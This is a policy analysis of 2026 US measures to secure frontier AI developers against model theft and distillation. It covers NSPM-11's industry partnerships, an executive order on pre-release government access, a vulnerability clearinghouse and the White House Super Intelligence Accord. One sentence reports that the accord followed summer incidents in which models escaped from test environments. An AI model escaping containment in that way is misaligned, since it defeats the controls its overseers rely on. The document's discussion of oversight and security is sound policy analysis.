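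China's commerce ministry rejected the September advisory as groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, quotes the ministry as calling distillation a neutral technique that developers worldwide use, including American ones. The ministry also accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese companies. In July, it had claimed that many American companies distilled Chinese models, according to *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (China Daily, 2026).

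The agencies and Kratsios agree that distillation can be legitimate, so the dispute is over how the laboratories got access. Many Chinese models are free to download under permissive licenses, so an American company can train on their answers without using false accounts. The charge of a double standard is harder to dismiss when it comes from authors and artists. American developers trained their models on huge amounts of other people's work, largely without permission, and are still fighting lawsuits over it. They can reply that they did not use thousands of fake customer accounts, but that will not satisfy writers whose permission they never sought.

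How much the laboratories gained is also uncertain. The September advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of their development, an inference from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But in the spring Just Security, which supports sanctions, said the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular laboratory. The ministry argues that some Chinese models appeared at about the same time as their leading American counterparts, which would leave little time to copy them. That is a reasonable point about the first version of a model, but MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day, which shows how quickly a laboratory can start collecting answers.

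Better evidence came in November from the Chinese side. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Z.AI missed its planned release of GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, partly because American safeguards against distillation had become more effective. This is one anonymous account of one model, but a laboratory that gained little from distillation would not have been delayed by losing it. On 23 November, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter of that size. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If so, better engineering can make up for at least some of the loss.

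## The June 2026 national security memorandum that replaced the Biden text

NSPM-11, which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026, is mainly about getting advanced AI to soldiers and intelligence officers faster. Only one paragraph, section 4(c), deals directly with protecting AI companies, although Government Executive (2026) reported that the memorandum also "focuses heavily" on protecting American models from foreign adversaries. Section 4(c) gives the Defense Department, the Energy Department, ODNI and the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to help secure the country's most advanced AI. The AI Action Plan had only recommended such work.

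Distillation is the only threat Trump named in the paragraph, and The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China* described it as the explicit concern, but the order is broader. Several kinds of assistance on Trump's list, such as vetting employees, could help against hackers and disloyal staff but would do nothing to stop a rival from querying a public model.

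The NSA must work through its AI Security Center. It set up the center in 2023 after a study of the theft and sabotage of AI models, according to the Associated Press' *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, which uses the center's new name, includes theft among the threats the center protects AI systems from, but describes the center's mission as promoting secure AI in national security systems and the "Defense Industrial Base", the companies that supply the military. That mission doesn't cover frontier developers with no defense contracts, so section 4(c) gives the center a clearer reason to help them.

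Companies can refuse the help, and agencies have a lot of freedom in how they provide it. Agencies must form partnerships, but the memorandum lists the six kinds of help only as things a partnership "may include". It does not set a minimum number of companies or define which technologies count as the most advanced. Agreements with two companies to hold one exercise a year might be enough to comply.

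### Six kinds of help

Threat intelligence is information about who is attacking and how. The NSA intercepts foreign communications, so it might learn that a foreign intelligence service has bought the password of an engineer at an American AI company. It could tell the company to reset the password without explaining how it knew. A vague warning that a foreign state is interested in the company's training code would be much less useful. Neither Biden nor Trump told agencies to declassify the helpful details or to give company staff security clearances.

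In a joint red-team exercise, government and company staff attack a system together to find its weaknesses. Trump wrote of "AI red-team exercises", which could mean attacking the models, as in the tests that Biden's directives covered. Attacking the company's defenses would be better preparation for spies. A mixed team might plant a worthless file that looks like a set of model weights, then see whether it can copy the file to an outside server without setting off an alarm. The NSA's hackers would be good at this because they know how foreign intelligence services work. They would also see many of the company's secrets, so a cautious company would want a written agreement on what they could access and keep.

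Personnel vetting is probably the most sensitive item. A company can check an applicant's references and past employers, but it usually can't find out whether the applicant has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, which an agency might know. The timing of a check also matters. Linwei Ding began copying Google's files about three years after he joined, so a check at hiring would probably have found nothing, but a later one might have turned up his dealings with Chinese start-ups.

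Trump set no rules for this vetting, including on whether employees must consent, what an agency may tell an employer, or how someone could challenge a mistake. An engineer might lose a job offer because of a relative's career in China and never learn why. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, points out that Trump's assurances on privacy refer to "American citizens", while the Constitution and privacy laws also protect noncitizens in the United States. EPIC was writing about how agencies use AI, but the wording should also worry foreign engineers at AI companies, who are the most likely to attract extra checks.

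Joint security research covers work that "the private sector cannot undertake alone". One candidate is hardware that keeps model weights encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that runs them, so a stolen disk would hold nothing usable. A company can design such hardware, but only the government knows in detail what a well-funded intelligence service can do to a chip in its own laboratory. The Energy Department's national laboratories could test it. Trump provided no money for this research and made the whole memorandum subject to available funding.

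Help with data centers can be physical, such as inspecting new equipment for hidden transmitters, or digital, such as checking whether outsiders can reach the cooling system's controls. When developers rent their computing from cloud companies, as many do, the cloud company must also agree to let the inspectors in.

The last item is technical support of the kind that agencies give defense contractors. The NSA offers contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious internet addresses and scanning their networks from outside for weak points. These services would help a small AI company more than they would help Google, which has a large security team. They are also the easiest kind of help to extend to many companies, because the NSA already runs them.

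All this help could cover unreleased models, since Trump referred to the country's "most cutting-edge" technologies. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written after the success of DeepSeek's model, put Chinese developers only seven to ten months behind American ones. Because that lead is so short, the theft of one unreleased model could erase most of it.

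### What changed from NSM-25

| Subject | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agencies | ODNI for threats to the supply chain, with Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security; Commerce's AI Safety Institute as industry's main contact | Defense, Energy, ODNI and the NSA |
| Help for companies | A general policy of "appropriate" assistance, and unclassified guidance | Partnerships with willing companies |
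| Deadline for that help | None | 3 October 2026 |
| Intelligence priority | Foreign operations against American AI; review due in 90 days | Foreign AI technology, uses and policies; no deadline |
| Critical nodes | ODNI to list them in 180 days, then agencies to reduce the risks | No task |
| Foreign investment | Committee on Foreign Investment to consider access to AI know-how | No task, but the committee keeps its legal powers |
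| Progress reports | Yearly, to the president | None on the partnerships |

The main improvement is a deadline for agencies to help companies directly. Trump's memorandum itself also addresses threat intelligence, whereas Biden's White House had promised timely warnings only in a fact sheet.

The partnerships were less new than the White House claimed. In September 2024, seven weeks before Biden signed NSM-25, The Washington Times (2024) reported that the NSA was already forming a small number of partnerships with important AI companies. More than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined the NSA's collaboration center by then. Gen. Timothy Haugh, then the NSA's director, told a conference that month that the AI Security Center could help protect intellectual property. Trump set a deadline for work the NSA had already begun on its own and brought in three other agencies.

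The change in intelligence priorities is a step backward for companies. Biden had focused on foreign threats to American AI, but Trump, in section 4(e) of NSPM-11, told ODNI to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on foreign AI technologies, including chips, data and models, along with foreign uses of AI and foreign AI policies that threaten the United States. The State Department must plan how to share the findings with allies. Like the AI Action Plan's similar recommendation, this work may reveal a theft after it happens but is unlikely to prevent one.

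Agencies can still watch for foreign spies under their normal powers, and the president's secret intelligence priorities may rank the subject highly. But the partnerships in section 4(c) can pass on only warnings that someone has already collected, and the memorandum does not direct anyone to collect more.

Section 4(c) also, oddly, gives no role to the FBI director or the homeland security secretary, although Trump addressed NSPM-11 to both and companies already turn to the FBI about suspected spies and to CISA about hacking. ODNI could still bring in the FBI. The agencies that section 4(c) does include must coordinate their dealings with companies only "when practicable". This is a weak instruction, because four of them might contact a company about the same server.

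Leaving out the Commerce Department and CAISI is easier to justify, because Commerce has much less access to secret intelligence than the NSA or ODNI. Giving the job to agencies that hold the intelligence makes sense if companies trust them.

It is harder to tell how much dropping the list of critical nodes matters, because there is no public sign that ODNI ever finished it. The list was a good idea because partnerships protect the companies that volunteer, and a small firm whose networking software runs in every large AI data center may not think of itself as an AI company. Whoever compiled the list would look for such firms. Trump wrote in his introduction that he wanted a "secure and resilient supply chain", but he gave no agency the job of finding its weak points.

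### The security baseline and the classified annex

Section 5(e) could eventually affect companies as well. It gave ODNI, the Defense Department and the NSA until 3 October 2026 to write a joint strategy for managing AI risks, with guidance that sets "baseline AI security practices". The departments of Homeland Security, Energy and the Treasury had to help. The NSA's director takes part as "National Manager", the official who oversees security for the government's classified and military networks.

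The strategy is meant to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of "America's most critical AI systems". In computer security, confidentiality means that outsiders can't read or copy a system, and integrity means that nobody has tampered with it. An agency can check for tampering by recording a digital fingerprint of a model's weights when they arrive and checking that it still matches each time the model starts, since changing even one weight would change the fingerprint. Availability means that the system works when people need it.

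The baseline applies only to the "national security enterprise", which Trump defined as the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It doesn't cover a company's own research computers, even though a frontier developer's best models are surely among the country's most critical AI systems. The baseline could still reach companies through contracts. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) predicted that agencies would turn the memorandum's general principles into contract terms and advised AI suppliers to watch for them. Agencies might then require a supplier to guard the weights of any model it sells them, and the supplier might find it simplest to protect all its models the same way.

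A good baseline is needed because NSPM-11 will put more copies of advanced models in more places, including government networks, where developers can no longer guard the copies themselves. According to the White House, the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to use their technology on its classified networks. Trump also ordered the agencies to start exchanging data and models across separate secure networks by 3 October.

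Even a strict security baseline would need to be enforced. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog that found Pentagon AI projects did not always follow the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines concern responsible use more than theft, but the same project managers would have to follow the baseline.

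Trump also announced a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due by 3 September 2026. Biden's annex dealt mainly with threats from adversaries, so the new one may contain orders on foreign spying that are missing from the public text, which could fill the gap in section 4(e). But Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on 5 June, 90 days before the new annex was due. Any secret orders in Biden's annex about protecting AI companies may have lapsed over the summer, unless the White House renewed them separately.

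### The rule against disabling systems

Agencies need companies to volunteer, but Trump was much stricter with the same companies elsewhere in the memorandum. Section 2(c) directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or significantly change an AI system the military depends on without the government's approval. If a company repeatedly acts against this or the memorandum's other main policies, agency heads must end its contracts, including its work as a subcontractor, as far as the law allows.

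The background is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of the company's models. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

The rule can be defended on security grounds. If a developer can switch off a military system remotely, so can a spy who takes over the developer's update server, or an employee working for a foreign government. Removing that ability protects the military from sabotage as well as contract disputes.

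The rule could also slow the response to an attack. If a developer discovers that intruders have altered a model the Air Force uses, the safest response may be to shut the model down within minutes, but the developer can't do that without approval. The two sides would have to agree in advance on an official who can approve a shutdown at any hour, and the memorandum does not require this.

The larger difficulty is trust. To help a company defend its models, government experts need to see how it stores the weights, who can change them and how it sends out updates. The Pentagon could use the same details to work out whether the company could disable a fielded system. Section 4(c) contains no promise that agencies will keep what they learn away from the officials who manage contracts. A company that expects a dispute with the Pentagon might reasonably accept threat warnings but refuse a joint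 red-team exercise.

Nguyen and Horowitz discuss this pressure in assessments for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nguyen, a former senior NSA official, sees the security partnerships as part of the government's leverage over companies whose technology it can't build itself. Contracts and security help are the incentives, and termination is the penalty. This describes the memorandum well, but security help is a poor reward for good behavior, because the country loses just as much if spies steal a model from a company that has fallen out with the Pentagon.

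Trump left some room to separate the two. Section 4(c) does not require a company to have a government contract. Agency heads can also delay ending a contract for up to a year, and the memorandum suggests "threat intelligence sharing" as one reason to do so. Agency heads must report each exception to the White House within 30 days.

In practice, the NSA has kept working with Anthropic. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites New York Times reporting that the agency had special arrangements with the company and was using versions of its Mythos model experimentally. Defense One also reports that parts of the NSA temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during an export control dispute between Anthropic and the administration. The rule against vendors disabling systems might not have prevented this, because the government's own restrictions had affected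 the NSA's access.

### What agencies had delivered by December 2026

Both sets of deadlines passed in the autumn. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists the plan for computing resources among the 120-day tasks, but the memorandum allows only 90 days for it. The table covers the tasks most relevant to security, plus the weapons directive.

| Task | Responsible | Deadline | Public evidence by early December |
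|---|---|---|---|
| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September | Unclear; the White House could issue it without an announcement |
| Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defense | 3 September | No clear sign of a new version |
| Plan for computing resources, including high-security sites | President's science adviser and the White House budget office | 3 September | Unclear |
| Partnerships with companies | Defense, Energy, ODNI and NSA | 3 October | Talks, but no announced partnership |
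| AI security strategy and baseline | ODNI, Defense and NSA | 3 October | Unclear; White House officials review it before publication |
| Standard methods for testing national security AI | Defense, through the NSA, and ODNI | 3 October | Unclear; parts may be classified |

For several of these tasks, the lack of public news is little evidence of whether agencies have done the work. They could have sent the White House the security strategy on time and still be waiting for comments in December. A revised weapons directive would be easier to notice because the current version is public and Congress is watching for the new one. Gallego (2026), a senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth a week after the memorandum to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced human judgment over the use of force.

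The best evidence on the partnerships comes from Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director. On 27 August, five weeks before the deadline, he said at a conference that "a lot of conversations" were taking place with industry, especially frontier developers, but he did not name any companies. He also said the NSA wanted access to "all the models", and Defense One connected his remarks mainly with testing models before release. Talks about testing may lead to talks about protecting the models, but Kosiba did not say that they had.

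The NSA did publish two relevant documents that autumn: the distillation advisory of 8 September, with CISA and the FBI, and the guidance of 16 October on AI agents, with CAISI and CISA. The advisory serves the goal in section 4(c) of protecting models from distillation. But both documents give every company the same advice, so neither proves that an agency was helping a particular developer. Trump had left the FBI, CISA and CAISI out of section 4(c), but the NSA's work with them suggests that they were still useful partners.

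At the start of December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the government and frontier developers had been talking privately since the summer about encryption, which protects bank transfers, military messages and other data. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break it. They had not broken it, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

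These talks show that companies will tell the NSA about something very sensitive, and section 4(c) depends on their willingness to do so. But the officials' fear suggests that they did not trust the companies' defenses, even though the deadline for partnerships to strengthen them had passed two months earlier. VandeHei noted that the companies still secure themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had restricted access to their findings. This was a sensible precaution against insiders, and the companies appear to have taken it on their own.

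Agencies may have signed partnerships by then and kept them quiet. A company might not want foreign spies, or its own customers, to know that the NSA was testing its network. The memorandum requires no public announcement or report to Congress, so outsiders may not find out for years.

### How outsiders judged the memorandum

Most early reactions focused on how the military and intelligence agencies would use AI and gave little attention to protecting companies. Speaking for Americans for Responsible Innovation in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the plans to update military AI policies and hire more technical experts. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) supported the White House's instinct on AI and urged it to let defenders use the models. According to Small Wars Journal, the memorandum put speed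 ahead of caution.

EPIC mainly objected that Trump had removed the framework published alongside NSM-25, including its minimum steps for managing risks. Trump ordered a new policy on AI in national security systems within 90 days, which could restore some of that framework. But EPIC was right that the memorandum itself tells agencies to respect civil liberties without explaining how.

Horowitz saw mostly continuity with Biden's policy and thought the biggest problem was credibility. He said the emphasis on accountability would be a meaningful step if officials took it seriously, but he doubted that people would trust this White House to carry it out. He also asked how the country would benefit from losing a leading AI company's talent and technology. He was asking about military contracts, but the question applies at least as much to counterintelligence, where a company has to decide whether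 to let government experts into its most sensitive systems.

Nguyen was more positive about the overall approach and wanted Congress to write its main elements into law and fund staff, computing and independent testing. He did not list the security partnerships among those elements. Under his proposal, a later president could still end the duty to offer them as easily as Trump ended NSM-25.

On 30 November, eight weeks after the deadline for the partnerships, *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argued that Washington must treat the security of frontier developers as a national security responsibility, "not a private business decision". Section 4(c) leaves it partly a business decision, because agencies have to offer help but a developer can decline if it finds the help too intrusive or too slow, however valuable its models are to a foreign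 government.

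## The June 2026 order on frontier models and the accord that followed

On 2 June 2026, three days before he signed NSPM-11, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It invites developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking abilities. Officials had grown worried after Anthropic warned that malicious hackers could misuse its Mythos model, which was very good at finding software flaws (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). Most of the order therefore concerns what hackers might do with AI, and it does much less to stop spies from stealing AI models.

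### What the order does about theft

Section 1 of the order makes it US policy to protect "American ingenuity and intellectual property from exploitation and theft by adversaries". Those words are broad enough to cover stolen model weights and distillation. But no later section assigns an agency to secure AI developers, or requires anyone to warn a company about spies, inspect its data center or help it vet staff. Three days later, in NSPM-11, Trump ordered partnerships that could include such help.

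Section 2 is mostly about the government's own networks. It also required CISA to make security tools easier to get for operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Only the section's plan for a clearinghouse on software flaws involves the AI industry directly.

Section 4 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, or who use it during a break-in to commit another crime. It cites the identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud laws, but not the trade secret theft and economic espionage laws that prosecutors used against Linwei Ding.

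Stealing an AI model can also be a crime committed with AI. If a foreign hacker used an AI agent to break into a developer's server and copy its model weights, the case would be a priority under section 4. It would not be a priority if the hacker broke in without AI, or if an engineer copied the weights using a valid password, even though the developer would lose the same weights.

President Biden's 2023 order at least required companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights, but Trump's order requests no information from them about their security.

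### Government access to unreleased models

Section 3, which bears more directly on espionage, gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA until 1 August to set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities and to design a voluntary framework with developers. A model that passes a classified threshold on the test is a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models qualify. Because the test measures only cyber abilities, it may miss a model that spies want for other reasons, such as its skill at designing chips.

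Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and help officials choose those partners. The partners may get the model well before the public does, so both they and the government could use it before its release. Press reports often describe the period incorrectly as 30 days before public release.

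An earlier draft would have given the government longer access, up to 90 days, which some industry officials had wanted to cut to 14. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, according to the lobbying firm BGR.

The order does not define access. Defense One describes three arrangements that the word might cover, and they expose a model to theft in different ways:

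| Kind of access | Where the weights would be | What a spy could gain |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses the model through the company's own service | With the developer | Use of a hijacked government account, which yields answers but not weights |
| The NSA runs the model in a government environment | With the developer and the government | Another copy of the weights to steal |
| The NSA uses the model to test the security of classified networks | Depends on the setup | Possibly the test results too, which might reveal weak points in those networks |

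The law firm Wilson Sonsini assumed that the government would hold "a pre-release copy of a frontier model" and therefore considered robust safeguards critical. If the government does hold a copy, a spy would have another place from which to steal the model.

How much this matters depends on how well the government guards its copy. Suppose a developer keeps its weights in three data centers, and a foreign intelligence service has an independent 1 percent chance of stealing them from each one in a given month. The chance of at least one theft that month is about 3.0 percent. A government copy with the same protection raises it to about 3.9 percent. If the chance of theft from the government's site is a tenth as high, the total is only about 3.1 percent.

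Networks built for classified work may be harder to hack from outside, but insiders can still steal from them. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, took a huge number of the agency's classified files. The order also does not mention deleting the government's copy of a model's weights after 30 days. A closed model's weights stay secret after launch, so a forgotten copy could remain worth stealing for months.

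Access through the company's service is safer but still carries some risk, because testers may need a version of the model with fewer restrictions than the public one. The UK's AI Security Institute turned off important cyber-safety filters when it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A spy who took over such a test account would have a more useful hacking tool than an ordinary subscription provides.

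Some of this exposure existed before June. In May, the Commerce Department expanded CAISI's agreements to test unreleased models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). That month, spy agencies and Commerce disagreed about who should test models, Nextgov/FCW reported in *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026). The order requires the other agencies to consult Commerce but leaves open whether CAISI and the NSA should share one set of arrangements. If both need the weights, sharing a single well-guarded copy would be safer than keeping two.

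### The reported safeguards

The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and leaves the details to the framework. The White House has not published the framework, so outsiders know about it mainly from people who attended or heard about a briefing for companies on 4 August.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported three safeguards for the review period. The models would be kept in high-security storage, detailed logs would record who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models".

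High-security storage is the most important of the three if the government takes a copy, but the report does not specify the security standard or whether the company or the government would run the site. Logs mainly help investigators after a theft. They can prevent one only if someone monitors them in real time and can cut off a user who suddenly starts copying large files.

It is unclear whose employees the last safeguard covers. Nolan took it to mean the developer's own staff, who would lose some or all of their access to the model while the government reviewed it. That would be a striking rule for a voluntary program. It would reduce the insider threat for a month, but researchers who use the new model daily would probably resent it. The safeguard could also mean government employees, in which case it is an ordinary precaution to limit how many officials see a sensitive system.

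Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in the review, which brings in more expertise but also gives a foreign intelligence service more people to recruit. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, so the government would see fewer early versions. This helps security a little, since each version is another set of weights to guard.

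These measures protect a model only during the review. A developer may have kept the same weights on its own servers for months beforehand, and the order sets no security terms for that period, so a spy could steal the model before the government saw it.

The trusted partners create a similar problem on a smaller scale. Axios reported that it was unclear who they would be or whether foreign governments could qualify. Partners who use a model through the developer's service never hold the weights, but a spy could try to hijack their accounts.

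### A framework kept from the public

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the framework by the deadline, after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. The order classifies the testing process but not the framework, so observers had expected the framework to be public. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", as Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

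The next day's briefing included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it.

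Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. A coalition from the left and right asked for the text, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan 2026), and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale 2026) described a lawsuit against federal agencies. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

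Government test results may also be harder to see. In a 26 June letter to two White House officials, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Some secrecy makes sense, because a foreign intelligence service would like to know where the government stores unreleased models and which officials can use them. But the White House could publish the general rules without those details. It could state, for example, whether the government receives weights, when it deletes them, and whether it must tell a developer about a break-in. A small company deciding whether to take part would need those answers, and so would a member of Congress judging whether the review makes theft more likely.

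The framework also leaves out open models. This weakens protection against theft only slightly, since a spy who steals such a model early gains only the time until its release. But it also means that the framework does not address Chinese developers that release open models after distilling American ones. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Axios in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for those developers, because it relies on companies that want to cooperate with the US government.

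### How far the reviews had gone

The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both offline. Two weeks later the government let the company offer Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. OpenAI limited its first release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved, and Google said in July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model.

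The controls on Anthropic were the harshest measure that month to keep an American model away from foreigners, but they were based on export law rather than the order. They restricted who could use the models, which does nothing to prevent theft of the weights. Critics such as the Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, regard these interventions and the framework together as de facto licensing.

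It is less clear how much of this work now takes place under the framework. Tim Kosiba of the NSA said in August that the agency wanted access to "all the models", but he did not say whether any developer had given it an unreleased one. Defense One concluded that his remarks did not show that the program was fully running.

Kosiba's wish goes well beyond the order, which covers only models above the cyber threshold and lets developers refuse. He may have meant ordinary commercial access, since the NSA also wants to use these models in its own work. If he meant copies of the weights, the NSA's computers would become one of the world's most attractive targets for AI theft, because a single break-in could yield every developer's models instead of just one company's.

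In early December, VandeHei reported that the NSA examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and sometimes slowed their release. The administration had rejected or pulled back several models. This suggests the reviews had become serious, but VandeHei did not describe how the government protected the models during them.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

The Treasury had until 2 July to set up the clearinghouse for software flaws, with advice from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House announced it as GOLD EAGLE on 14 July. *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (White House, 2026) said the clearinghouse had already begun to receive and rank reports of flaws.

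GOLD EAGLE is needed because AI now finds software flaws so quickly. If five companies scan the same popular program with AI, they may report the same flaw five times and overwhelm the volunteers who maintain the program. GOLD EAGLE is supposed to combine those reports, check that the flaw is real, decide how urgent it is and help get a fix to everyone who runs the program. Closed models, including Mythos, do some of the searching, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*.

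The law firm K&L Gates explains in *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) that the clearinghouse passes selected reports to VINCE, a platform that Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run since 2020. The platform lets the person who found a flaw work with the software's supplier on a fix before anyone publishes the details. CISA had already used VINCE for its own program.

AI developers could benefit from faster fixes, but only in the way any other user of the same software would. Treasury's public statements suggested that banks were the early priority.

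The clearinghouse also creates a new target for spies, a list of serious unfixed flaws that a foreign intelligence service could use to break into thousands of organizations, including AI developers. The Defense Department sponsors the institute, which handles sensitive information from government and industry and must stay independent of commercial interests. These are good reasons to trust the institute's motives, but they do not prove that its network is secure.

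By the end of July, the administration had not explained how companies should take part or how it would keep their reports confidential. K&L Gates also doubted that companies could count on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to limit their liability. The law had lapsed in 2025, and Congress had revived it through short extensions, but only until 30 September 2026. A report sent through a university's platform also might not count as sharing with the government. A cautious developer that found a flaw in its own servers might reasonably have waited for clearer rules before reporting it.

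### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord followed incidents that summer in which models escaped from test environments.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

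| Layer | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behavior, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from hacking systems in unintended ways |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the other three layers and make sure the company acts on them |

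As reported, none of these four commitments concerns foreign theft. The cyber risks in the first layer are harms a model might do to others. A company could meet all four and still let hundreds of employees copy its weights. The text is about a page long without the signatures, so reporters would have been unlikely to miss a promise to guard against spies.

The accord also creates no legal duty, though its text leaves open the possibility of later laws or regulations. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but described it as only "a start". Microsoft, which took part in the August briefing and runs data centers for other AI developers, did not sign it.

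The White House announced deadlines for the accord on 3 December, according to Reuters. It said that the six companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, and that minimum standards for internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. The president's AI task force, which he had announced in October, set the schedule.

The companies will therefore have to choose auditors a month before they know the minimum standards the auditors are supposed to check. They could make up for this by hiring firms with a wide range of skills, including experience in protecting secrets from foreign governments.

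The January standards could still cover theft, because the companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. A useful rule would prevent any employee from copying a model's weights without a second person's approval. An auditor could test this by asking an engineer to try copying them without one. Companies would need to vet the auditors as carefully as their own staff, because the auditors would learn a great deal about how each company guards its models.

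## Whether the agencies had the staff, money and coordination

In June 2026 President Trump gave new AI security work to several agencies, some of which had lost many employees since he returned to office. In October he added a White House task force to coordinate the government's work on AI.

### Staff and budgets

CISA's losses are the best documented. It had about 3,400 employees in January 2025 and about 2,400 by the end of that year. For fiscal year 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by $495 million, roughly a sixth. By June 2026 CISA was on its third acting director, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide by Horizon, an organization that places technical experts in federal offices.

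Trump's June order gave CISA more to do. The agency had to help with the classified test and with tools for infrastructure operators, speed up the defense of civilian agencies' networks, and supply those agencies with AI security tools. CISA also has a program for working with leading AI companies on cyber defense. That program is the most useful part of the agency for a frontier developer, but it has to compete with these other tasks for experienced staff.

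ODNI planned even deeper cuts. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that the office would shrink by more than 40 percent by the end of September and save over $700 million a year. ODNI includes the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which coordinates counterintelligence across the government and briefs companies on foreign spying. The cuts would not necessarily mean fewer people catching spies, because other agencies run most of the operations. But ODNI exists to coordinate, and Biden had asked it for a list of critical nodes that drew on five departments. That list had been due only four months before Gabbard's announcement.

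The clearest sign of strain at the FBI is the reassignment of agents to immigration enforcement. In October 2025 Senator Mark Warner released bureau figures showing that nearly a quarter of its agents were assigned to that work. The figure covers all agents, so it is only indirect evidence about counterintelligence. Still, spy cases are slow, and an agent who spends six months on other work may lose touch with the company security officers who would report a suspicious employee.

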